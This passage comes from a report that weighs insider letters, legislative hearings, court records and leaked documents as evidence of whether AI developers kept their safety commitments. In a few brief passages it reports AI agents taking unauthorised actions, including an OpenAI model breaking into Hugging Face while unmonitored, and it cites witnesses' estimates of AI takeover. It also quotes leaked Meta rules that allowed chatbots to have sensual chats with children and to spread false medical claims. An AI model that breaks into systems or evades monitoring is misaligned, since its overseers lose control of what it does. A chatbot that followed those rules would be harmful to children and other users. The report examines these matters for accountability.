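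Robinson does not accuse OpenAI of breaking the Preparedness Framework or publishing a false safety report in any of the passages these outlets quote. He knew the framework well enough to recognise a breach, so his silence is slight evidence that there was no obvious one. The evidence is weak because he may have owed the company confidentiality, and because he had chosen a different subject. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he thought the discussion had to go deeper than particular rules or new laws. If he is right about the culture, OpenAI could follow every rule he helped to write and still be too careless.

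In a statement quoted by The Indian Express, OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage and secure. It said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. According to Mint, the company also said it was working with more external evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch problematic behaviour earlier in training.

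The claim about pauses has some support. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. She also reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. The quoted reply does not dispute the incidents. Improving monitoring after a break-in is an example of the approach Robinson criticises, fixing problems after they happen, although a very careful company would do the same.

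The essay appeared a day after the Wall Street Journal reported that three OpenAI safety researchers had left. The company said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. 凤凰网 collected online reactions from readers. One praised Robinson for treating safety as a subject with an existing literature and established practices. Another wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold.

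### Comparing the statements

| Statement | Speaker's position | Most checkable content | Bearing on adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn*, 2024 | Thirteen staff, six of them in unknown roles | Terms of their contracts | Indirect: a reason why breaches might stay hidden |
| Adler, January 2025 | Former OpenAI researcher | None; a forecast | None |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Head of a safeguards team at Anthropic | None without a named decision | A lead to follow |
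| Hitzig, February 2026 | OpenAI research scientist | Whether OpenAI labels advertisements and keeps them out of answers | Prediction of a future breach |
| Benton, August 2026 | Member of Anthropic's safety team | None; a forecast | None |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | What colleagues believe | Mildly favourable to Anthropic |
| Robinson, October 2026 | Lead author of OpenAI's safety reports | Two incidents and the pace of launches | Indirect: where to look for rushed work |

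Closeness to safety work did not make these statements more specific. Sharma ran a safeguards team, but his statement contained less that a reader could check than Hitzig's, which was about advertising. Hitzig could point to a public promise by OpenAI, whereas a safety lead's best evidence is usually confidential. The signatories of the 2024 letter had complained that their contracts kept them from sharing that kind of information.

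## Testimony and letters to lawmakers

Lawmakers can press an insider for details that an open letter or a resignation statement leaves out. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, told a US Senate subcommittee that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". That claim is too general to check, but when Senator Richard Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she named two launches that outsiders can look into.

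### What a hearing adds and what it lacks

A hearing leaves a public record. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) covers the whole session of 17 September 2024 at which Toner spoke, including answers that did not help the witnesses' case. Committees can also send follow-up questions in writing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the printed record of an earlier hearing by the same subcommittee, includes written answers from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

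Congressional committees may put witnesses under oath, but they do not always do so. Blumenthal swore in all four witnesses in 2024. A sworn witness who wilfully states something material that they do not believe commits perjury, which carries up to five years in prison. Another federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make false statements to a committee's investigation, even without an oath. An oath gives witnesses good reason not to invent events, but it does little to test a forecast or a judgement of culture, because a sincere witness can be wrong about either.

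A committee can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, to a company that is unwilling to cooperate. A subpoena may also help an insider whose confidentiality agreement allows testimony required by law. If the recipient refuses to comply, the committee may need a court to enforce the order.

Hearings rarely settle an allegation. Lawmakers often have no internal documents to put to the witness, the company has no right to cross-examine its accusers, and most hearings end without a finding. No company witness testified at the September 2024 hearing. When Blumenthal said all four witnesses had left their companies over safety concerns, nobody pointed out that Google had dismissed one of them, Margaret Mitchell, in 2021.

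### The Senate hearing of September 2024

The witnesses had seen different parts of the industry. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) draws on his three years as a researcher at OpenAI, which he left in February 2024. From 2021 to November 2023, Toner served on the nonprofit board that governs OpenAI. *Written Testimony for the U.S. Senate Subcommittee* (Mitchell, 2024) describes how Mitchell started an AI ethics team at Google. *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (Harris, 2024) is about Facebook and its parent company Meta, where Harris worked on election interference and responsible AI from 2018 to 2023.

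The table lists their checkable claims, taken from the written statements and the transcript.

| Claim | Basis | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|
| For long periods, hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4 (Saunders) | His own access as an engineer | Records of the flaws, with the dates when OpenAI found and fixed them |
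| OpenAI often promised customers a release date first and decided how much safety work to do afterwards (Saunders) | His time at the company; he named no launch | Messages to customers, test plans and release schedules |
| The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, struggled to get resources (Saunders) | Membership of the team, though the leaders resigned after he did | Requests for computing power and what the team received |
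| Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board (Toner) | Public reports | The board's approvals and the release date |
| OpenAI staff raised concerns that the company had not fully carried out its safety commitments before launching GPT-4o (Toner) | Public reports about events after she left | Test logs and the launch schedule |
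| Promotions and raises at Google rewarded launches (Mitchell) | Her work at Google | Promotion criteria and decisions |
| Two Meta safety teams no longer exist (Harris) | Former member of both | Staff records, and who took over the work |

Saunders's security claim is the most useful for judging whether OpenAI kept its commitments, because he was describing what he himself could have done and a company normally keeps records of security flaws. He did not claim that anyone had exploited them. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised the White House that it would invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numerical values a thief would need to copy a model. Saunders worked at OpenAI both before and after that promise but gave no dates for the flaws, so his testimony does not show whether they persisted afterward. No senator asked when they existed or who had known about them.

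Witnesses gave more detail about testing when questioned. In his written statement, Saunders gave his judgement that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". Asked about incentives, he described how this happened: the company told customers when it would ship a product, and then office politics helped determine how much safety work staff could do. He added that OpenAI was reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow researchers down. Toner described the same pattern of launch dates determining safety work "in some companies", but did not say which. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if either had named a launch they had seen from the inside.

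Toner said that confidentiality obligations limited what she could discuss, and she relied on press reports for both of her examples. Her sworn testimony therefore adds little independent support for those two allegations, even though she was on the board when GPT-4 came out. Court records contain more of what she says she saw as a director.

One of Toner's answers favoured OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley read out earlier testimony by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, that OpenAI tests every new system extensively before release and engages outside experts for reviews and independent audits. Hawley asked whether this was accurate. Toner replied that it was "possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way", but that the real questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. She had little reason to defend Altman, so her answer is good evidence that OpenAI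 did carry out such tests and outside reviews. It also shows how little Altman had promised, because a company can call a hurried test extensive and nobody can prove otherwise without a stated standard.

Mitchell and Harris mainly explained why staff might neglect safety without being told to. Mitchell told the senators that nobody is promoted for preventing bad headlines, and that responsible AI staff were usually absent when companies made critical decisions. Harris recalled an acquaintance at Facebook who avoided safety teams because their members could never show their achievements. Their accounts suggest similar incentives at two companies, but neither witness identified a promised step that a company failed to take. The end of a team, as with OpenAI's Preparedness team, also does not show that its work stopped.

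Harris also attached a New York Times article to his statement. The article reported that in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's top lawyer told the executives who reviewed new AI products that the company would speed up approvals in a "green lane". They eventually compromised on a limited release that Google would call an experiment. One executive said his own standards would be at least as high as usual. The article offers useful leads about Google, but accepting it as an attachment did not mean the committee had checked its claims.

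Saunders also thought that artificial general intelligence, AI roughly as capable as a human, could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. He put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous happening in about that time at 10 percent or more. Toner said she did not know how much time remained, but she would be less worried about OpenAI's procedures if its research advanced more slowly than the company's most aggressive predictions.

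Much of the testimony consisted of policy proposals:

- Toner wanted transparency requirements, research on measuring AI, independent audits, more technical expertise in government, clearer liability for harm and stronger protection for whistleblowers.
- Saunders asked for tests by outsiders before and after release, a clear government contact for insiders, and protection for staff who report serious risks even if no law has been broken.
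- Mitchell wanted research funding and mandatory documentation of data and models.
- Harris wanted licensing, liability and labels in AI-generated content that are hard to remove.

The hearing does not appear to have led to the release of any company documents. The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for the hearing, *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists the four written statements and nothing from the companies.

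### The senators' letters to OpenAI

Two months before the hearing, on 22 July 2024, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would keep its 2023 promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research, and whether it would stop enforcing permanent nondisparagement clauses. They also asked how employees could raise concerns and whether government agencies could test the company's next major model before release.

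OpenAI replied on 31 July that it had promised at least 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, over several years, and had always meant this for safety work across the company. It also said it had removed nondisparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed to them, and had set up a hotline for staff. By the September hearing, it had agreed to share models with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, before and after release.

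OpenAI's answer about computing power is the least satisfactory. When it announced the pledge in July 2023, together with the Superalignment team, it said the computing power was for solving the alignment of superintelligence. The team's complaints about resources do not prove a breach if the pledge always covered other safety work, but they are much stronger evidence of one if it covered only superintelligence alignment. OpenAI did not say in its reply how much computing power any team had received, so the senators could not tell whether it was keeping the promise under either reading.

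On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI for its current staff agreements, following a whistleblower complaint to the securities regulator. The request was well suited to checking OpenAI's assurances, since a lawyer can read in a contract what it forbids. But a senator acting alone cannot issue a subpoena, so OpenAI could choose how much of the request to answer.

### The New York City Council hearing of October 2026

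On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned both former researchers and company representatives. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that the session was the first hearing of all 51 members since 2022. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September, testified voluntarily and in person. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, appeared remotely under subpoena.

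OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to take part only after the office of Julie Menin, the council's speaker, warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Meta had agreed earlier. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that the company witnesses testified under oath. Three of the four worked on policy, and the fourth, Logan Graham, leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Policy staff can explain a company's rules, but they are less likely to have watched a test or attended the meeting that approved a release.

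According to Stan, Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Anthropic's own figures support the first claim. In June the company said that Claude, its AI model, had written more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May. Coxon could have seen the careless checking himself, at least on his own teams, but he did not point to a rule that it broke. Testing this second claim would require records of how staff reviewed the code and which faults they missed. Mint reports that Coxon shared his concerns with his bosses at Anthropic before he left, so there may be messages showing what he raised and how they responded.

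Kokotajlo said it had taken OpenAI days to find out about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. This matches OpenAI's account, in which the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. But Kokotajlo had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, so on this point he was an outside expert repeating public information. He also said that developers were poor at spotting misaligned AI and getting worse at it.

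Turner made the most specific allegation. He said he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. He said Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing what he had sent. Turner is a first-hand source for what he sent, and a few emails and the signing date could confirm or refute much of the rest. To show that Google broke a commitment, he would also need to point to a rule that required Google to finish the review before signing. He had already published the allegation in July, in an essay about leaving the company.

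Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. The researchers' warnings are not fully independent of one another. According to Mint, Coxon met Kokotajlo before resigning, and Kokotajlo told him that leaving was the right decision.

The companies replied mostly in general terms. Menin asked each representative to quantify the risk in the worst case. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer did not know and said even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. Dwyer added that the company should not train models without an extremely strong case that it could keep them under human control. Menin called the response "flippant at best".

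Dwyer's second point matters more for adherence than the missing number. But like OpenAI's September post on safety cases, it describes what the company should do and is not a promise.

OpenAI had also written to the council before the hearing. In the letter, quoted in CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*, an executive wrote that the company tests models for dangerous capabilities and monitors "for failures of our safeguards". In July, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. The letter may have been accurate by October, but to judge that, council members would have needed to know which models OpenAI was monitoring and when it had started.

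Graham said that Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation" and had to work relentlessly on the science of reducing risks. Google's Alice Friend called for a comprehensive federal framework. Meta said that safety was "core to everything we do". These statements concern regulation and safety in general and do not address Coxon's claim about code or Turner's claim about the Pentagon contract.

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not attend the hearing despite a subpoena. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Menin planned to ask a judge to enforce it. The council does not appear to have obtained internal records from any of the developers. It was considering ten bills, including one that would require outside validation of some AI systems before they are used in the city and another that would give whistleblowers a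 share of fines.

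## Court records: filings, depositions and trial testimony

A court can make a company hand over internal documents and let it question its accusers under oath, two things lawmakers rarely manage to do. Both happened in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder and the main early donor, sued in August 2024, claiming that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity into a business that enriched insiders. His lawyers relied on former executives, directors and safety staff, several of whom described how OpenAI reviewed its models in 2022 and 2023. The case ended in May 2026 without a decision on whether their accounts were accurate.

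### How much each kind of court material is worth

This table runs from the weakest material to the strongest, judged by how much checking each kind has usually had.

| Material | Checks on it | What it can show about adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, which opens a lawsuit | The lawyers need a reasonable basis for it, but usually nobody swears to it | What the plaintiff hopes to prove |
| Amicus brief | Unsworn, unless its authors attach declarations | What informed outsiders want the court to consider |
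| Sworn declaration, a signed written statement | The penalty for perjury, but no questions | What the signatory claims to know, often in words a lawyer helped to choose |
| Deposition | An oath and questions from opposing lawyers, with no judge in the room | What the witness knows first-hand, and where that knowledge stops |
| Exhibit, such as an email or memo | Someone normally has to confirm where it came from | What a person wrote at the time |
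| Cross-examined trial testimony | An oath and hostile questions in front of a judge or jury | The same as a deposition, after both sides have had time to prepare |
| Judicial finding | A judge or jury has weighed both sides' evidence | Whether a disputed event happened, if the case turned on it |

The order has exceptions. A dated message written the week of a launch can be better evidence than a witness's confident recollection three years later, even if that recollection held up under cross-examination.

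Complaints need the most caution because they are public from the first day and easy to quote. A former engineer at Musk's xAI sued the company in June 2026. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports his claim that xAI fired him after he repeatedly warned about safety and bias in its chatbot, Grok. He is a first-hand source for those warnings, but the complaint gives only his explanation for the dismissal.

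Some complaints contain no insider evidence that a developer missed a safety step. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to freeze the most advanced AI development at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits quoted executives' warnings of catastrophe, which are forecasts. No defendant had yet responded.

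Questioning in a deposition can correct a claim that a party has repeated for years. Musk had said he donated $100 million to OpenAI. In his September 2025 deposition he accepted that he "was mistaken", and his amended complaint gave a figure closer to $44.8 million, according to The Indian Express' *‘Grok hasn’t driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has’* (2026). At trial he testified to roughly $38 million in donations and rent, Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports.

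### The former employees' brief

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked the court to accept an amicus brief. The twelve included Steven Adler and Rosie Campbell, who later testified at the trial. Four others had signed their names to the 2024 letter on the right to warn: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. Because of this overlap, the brief and the letter are not evidence that two independent groups of insiders reached the same view.

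The twelve argued that OpenAI would violate its mission if its nonprofit gave up control of the business. They feared that a company answering to shareholders would cut corners on safety. They also doubted that it would honour a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and help that rival instead.

Those claims were predictions, but the former employees also had first-hand evidence of what OpenAI had told its staff. They recalled that the company used nonprofit control to recruit people, and that Altman called the nonprofit's oversight paramount at a staff meeting in late 2020. Recordings or notes of the meeting could confirm that remark. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the conversion of its business that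 October. The brief is useful evidence of what OpenAI led employees to expect, but it did not identify a model that had missed a safety test.

### Sutskever and Murati on the safety board

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, gave his deposition on 1 October 2025. Two years earlier, at the request of OpenAI's independent directors, he had sent them a 52-page memo arguing that Sam Altman should be removed. He began the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In one section he wrote that Altman had lied to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, about the company lawyer Jason Kwon's view of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models with Microsoft. The model at issue was GPT-4 Turbo.

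OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever how he knew. He said that all the screenshots in that section had come from Murati and that he had never discussed the matter with Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to, though at the time he had believed he knew. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he still thought second-hand knowledge was a good reason to investigate further.

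The memo became an exhibit, and it is strong evidence of what information the independent directors had before they fired Altman in November 2023. It is weaker evidence on whether OpenAI skipped a safety review, because that claim is only as reliable as Murati's own knowledge. Other parts are weaker still. Sutskever wrote that Altman's previous employer had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but he had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. Sutskever did not check with that executive. He also passed on a similar story about Brockman without checking with Brockman.

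On 6 May 2026, jurors heard a recorded deposition from Murati. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) relays The Verge's account that Altman had told Murati the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

This is the most important testimony from the trial about a specific safety step. Murati took part in the conversation, held a senior post and risked prosecution if she lied. But she is a first-hand source only for what Altman told her. Kwon was better placed to say what the lawyers had decided. Even if Altman misled her, the model may still have been reviewed before release, because she could have discovered the problem in time and insisted on a review. The safety board's records would show whether one took place.

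It is also unclear which public commitment a missed review would have broken. OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, after Altman had been fired and reinstated. Its July 2023 commitments to the White House covered testing but did not mention the Deployment Safety Board. Skipping the board's review might have violated an internal rule or an agreement with Microsoft without breaking a public commitment.

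Murati's complaints about Altman went beyond this episode. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". But she had wanted him to stay, which makes it harder to dismiss her testimony as an attempt to remove him.

Khaleej Times reports that she said Altman was "creating chaos", while Bloomberg reports that she said this about Musk. The first version fits the rest of her testimony better, since Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, but anyone relying on the phrase should check the recording or transcript.

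### What the directors learned, and how

Helen Toner gave much more detail in her deposition than in the Senate, where she relied on press reports. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reports that she testified the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, adds that Toner saw screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because the board was used to "not being very informed about things", and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board with oversight.

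Toner is a first-hand source for the information she received as a director. Shivon Zilis, another former director, also testified that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the board. Zilis has children with Musk, so she was not a neutral witness. However, board emails could easily have contradicted both women, and OpenAI does not appear to have produced any that did.

OpenAI had made no public promise to clear ChatGPT with its directors, so failing to tell them about the launch did not break a public safety commitment. Toner's other example comes closer to a breach. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a press summary of the events around his dismissal, reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not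 tell the directors about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India.

Comparing the committee's approvals with the minutes of the board meeting would test the claim about the three enhancements. If the approvals list one enhancement and the minutes list three, the board received false information about a safety review. Altman might still have made an honest mistake, and a record of what he had been told before the meeting would help settle that.

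Lopatto reports that Toner also described the safety board's methods as having become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, a judgement partly to OpenAI's credit. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, because there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. If she is right, OpenAI could have held every review it promised and still learned little about the danger.

Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018 and resigned after Altman's return, also testified by recorded deposition. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she described "buckets of concerns" about lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. She said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She was increasingly unsure that the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the business, at a time when she expected the stakes for safety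 to rise. In the testimony that The Mendocino Voice reports, she named no review that OpenAI had missed.

Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all doubted Altman's honesty, but they relied partly on the same evidence. Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, which he sent to Toner and McCauley. The directors also had some experiences of their own, such as the ChatGPT launch, but on the GPT-4 Turbo review, Sutskever and the directors who read his memo relied on Murati.

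### Campbell's testimony and the paid experts

Rosie Campbell testified in person on 7 May. In 2024 she worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She told jurors that the company had become less focused on research and more focused on products. She worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. When OpenAI dissolved her team late in 2024, it offered the members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted.

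As a member of the team, Campbell had direct knowledge of its closure. Her claim that the culture changed is a judgement, though an informed one. According to The Mendocino Voice, she thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without the kind of work the team did. She did not say that the company had promised to keep the team.

While cross-examining Musk's witness, OpenAI's lawyers suggested that safety and commerce depend on each other. They asked whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power, such as Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She also conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety compared favourably with xAI's. As Musk's witness, she had no reason to flatter OpenAI, but she had never worked at xAI and was judging it from outside. The comparison is also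 weak evidence of whether OpenAI kept its safety commitments, because a company can be more careful than a rival and still break its own promises.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on how nonprofits are run, testified after her. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

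Schizer's answer was an opinion on facts that Molo still had to prove, but it could easily be misquoted as evidence that the events happened. Murati's testimony supports the part about a false statement, but Sutskever could not say whether the review had taken place. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated his fees so far at $300,000 to $375,000. High fees are normal for experts and do not make an opinion wrong, but the side that pays chooses which assumptions to put to the expert.

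### OpenAI's answer at trial

When Altman took the stand on 12 May, Molo opened by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman answered, "I believe so," and acknowledged that people had called him a liar. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he rejected the testimony depicting him as dishonest. He also told jurors that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). His general denial of dishonesty does little to rebut Murati's account of one conversation, whereas a message from the legal team clearing the model would have rebutted it directly.

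The next day Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, described a February 2018 staff meeting that about 50 to 60 people attended, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Musk was leaving the board and planned to pursue AGI at Tesla. Achiam, who had joined OpenAI only months earlier, told him that racing to build it looked unsafe and reckless. Musk called him a jackass. Musk's lawyer suggested that Musk had meant to push Achiam out of his comfort zone, but Achiam thought Musk "was just upset that he had been challenged", 凤凰网 reports.

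Two colleagues later gave Achiam a golden trophy of a donkey's rear end, inscribed "never stop being a jackass for safety". One of them was Dario Amodei, who went on to found Anthropic. OpenAI's lawyers offered the trophy as evidence, but the judge did not want it as an exhibit.

*OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) reports that Achiam was one of several witnesses who disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit. Achiam's account of the outburst is first-hand, and dozens of people could confirm it. It damaged Musk's claim to be the defender of safety, and it suggests that in 2018 a new employee could challenge the main donor and keep his job. But the incident took place more than five years before OpenAI had a safety framework, so it cannot show whether the company followed one.

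### Why the verdict leaves the testimony where it was

Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* records that OpenAI, in its closing argument on 14 May, asked jurors who was telling the truth. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had also said that the trial came down to whom jurors believed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), whose reporter had seen no conclusive document after two weeks. The verdict did not settle who was telling the truth.

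On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that Musk planned to appeal.

A time limit depends on when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong. Jurors could conclude that Musk had waited too long whether or not they believed Murati. The verdict would probably have been the same whether or not Altman had misled her, so it is not evidence for either version. OpenAI won the case but did not obtain a finding that its safety reviews were sound.

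A ruling on the merits might not have settled the matter either. Musk's claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which concern the purpose and assets of a charity. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that the judge had told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Evidence about the Deployment Safety Board mattered mainly because it bore on Altman's honesty and the nonprofit's oversight. Jurors could have decided for Musk because of the Microsoft investment without reaching a view on GPT-4 Turbo.

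### Raine v. OpenAI

Injury suits address testing more directly. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with GPT-4o in ChatGPT for months. His parents claim that the product was defective, that OpenAI failed to warn users and that its negligence contributed to his death.

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They also allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. If they can prove it, the second allegation would be particularly valuable evidence because it identifies a specific decision, who made it and when.

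The insider evidence in the complaint is mostly second-hand. The Raines cite the resignations of Sutskever and Jan Leike that week, Leike's public criticism of the company, and press reports in which employees described hurried testing. Repeating a newspaper's anonymous source in a complaint does not corroborate it. The family also has strong evidence in Adam's conversations with ChatGPT, but these show how the model behaved, not how long OpenAI tested it.

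In an amended complaint in October 2025, the Raines also alleged that OpenAI had loosened its instructions on how the model should handle conversations about self-harm. That claim is easier to check, because OpenAI publishes versions of those instructions. In its answer the following month, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

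The Raines could win without showing that OpenAI breached its safety framework. The version in force in May 2024 tracked cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy but not self-harm, so a full set of its tests might have missed the failure the family describes. Even if testing was cut to a week, the family could lose because a jury doubts that the model caused Adam's death. As of mid-November 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the testing allegation.

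The suit could still reveal the test plans, the launch schedule and any messages in which staff asked for more time. Other injury suits involve broader allegations. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes one, filed in November 2026, whose plaintiffs allege that OpenAI puts engagement ahead of safety.

### What lawsuits keep out of view

The public sees the documents that one side wanted to use and the judge allowed. Musk's lawyers looked for evidence that Altman was dishonest, so they had little reason to present a review that went smoothly. OpenAI had little reason to volunteer one that went badly. Readers therefore can't tell from the record how many reviews went well or badly.

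Musk was also a competitor. He sought tens of billions of dollars, the removal of Altman and Brockman and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion, any of which could have helped xAI. The judge pointed out that he was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described. His motive explains why the case focused so heavily on Altman's character, but it does not make Murati's testimony false. She might never have had to answer the question under oath if the plaintiff had not been very rich.

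Witnesses have interests of their own. Sutskever was not sure who was paying his lawyers but assumed it was OpenAI. On their instructions, he declined to say how much his OpenAI shares were worth when the board fired Altman, which would help a reader judge the pressure on him to support Altman's return. His lawyers designated the deposition highly confidential from the outset, and the version that circulated online is missing pages 133 to 165 and 170 to 299. He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman and testified that various lawyers had copies.

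Settlements can end a case before anyone testifies. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' suits over harm to teenagers and did not disclose the terms. Such a settlement may compensate the families well, but the public sees only the complaint and the denial, without any test records.

A government plaintiff may have less reason to accept secrecy. The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. Unlike Musk, Bonta does not sell a competing model. His allegations are so far only claims in a complaint, but they concern OpenAI's safety commitments much more directly than Musk's did.

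## Leaked documents

A leaked document can reach the public while the policy or model it describes is still in use, but often no one has confirmed where it came from. Courts usually release internal documents long after they were written, though a witness can normally confirm their origin.

Documents have some advantages over recollections. They were written at the time, usually by someone who did not expect a dispute, and their wording does not change as memories fade. Names and dates can show who approved a decision and which version of a commitment was in force. An employee who remembers that "the rules allowed it" may have forgotten an exception that a copy of the rules would show. But a document can still be wrong if the person who wrote it was misinformed.

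Leaked documents raise four questions:

1. **Is it authentic?** The company's own confirmation is the best evidence. Without it, a journalist can ask people who received the document.
2. **Is it complete?** A leaker or an editor chooses which pages the public sees, and the exception may be on another page.
3. **Was it a draft or adopted policy?** Sign-offs and version histories help to distinguish them.
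4. **Did people follow it?** A rule shows what staff were supposed to do. Logs and test results are better evidence of what they did.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", Meta's internal rules for its AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The document ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training the chatbots (Reuters, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison, 2025).

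Meta's AI rules permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also let chatbots generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to the Reuters report carried by Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*. Meta confirmed that the document containing the rules was authentic.

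Reuters reviewed the document, but most readers saw only a few examples and could easily miss one qualification. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* notes that an acceptable reply was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Because Meta was setting a minimum standard, the document is weaker evidence of the replies it wanted, but the minimum is the most important part of a safety rule.

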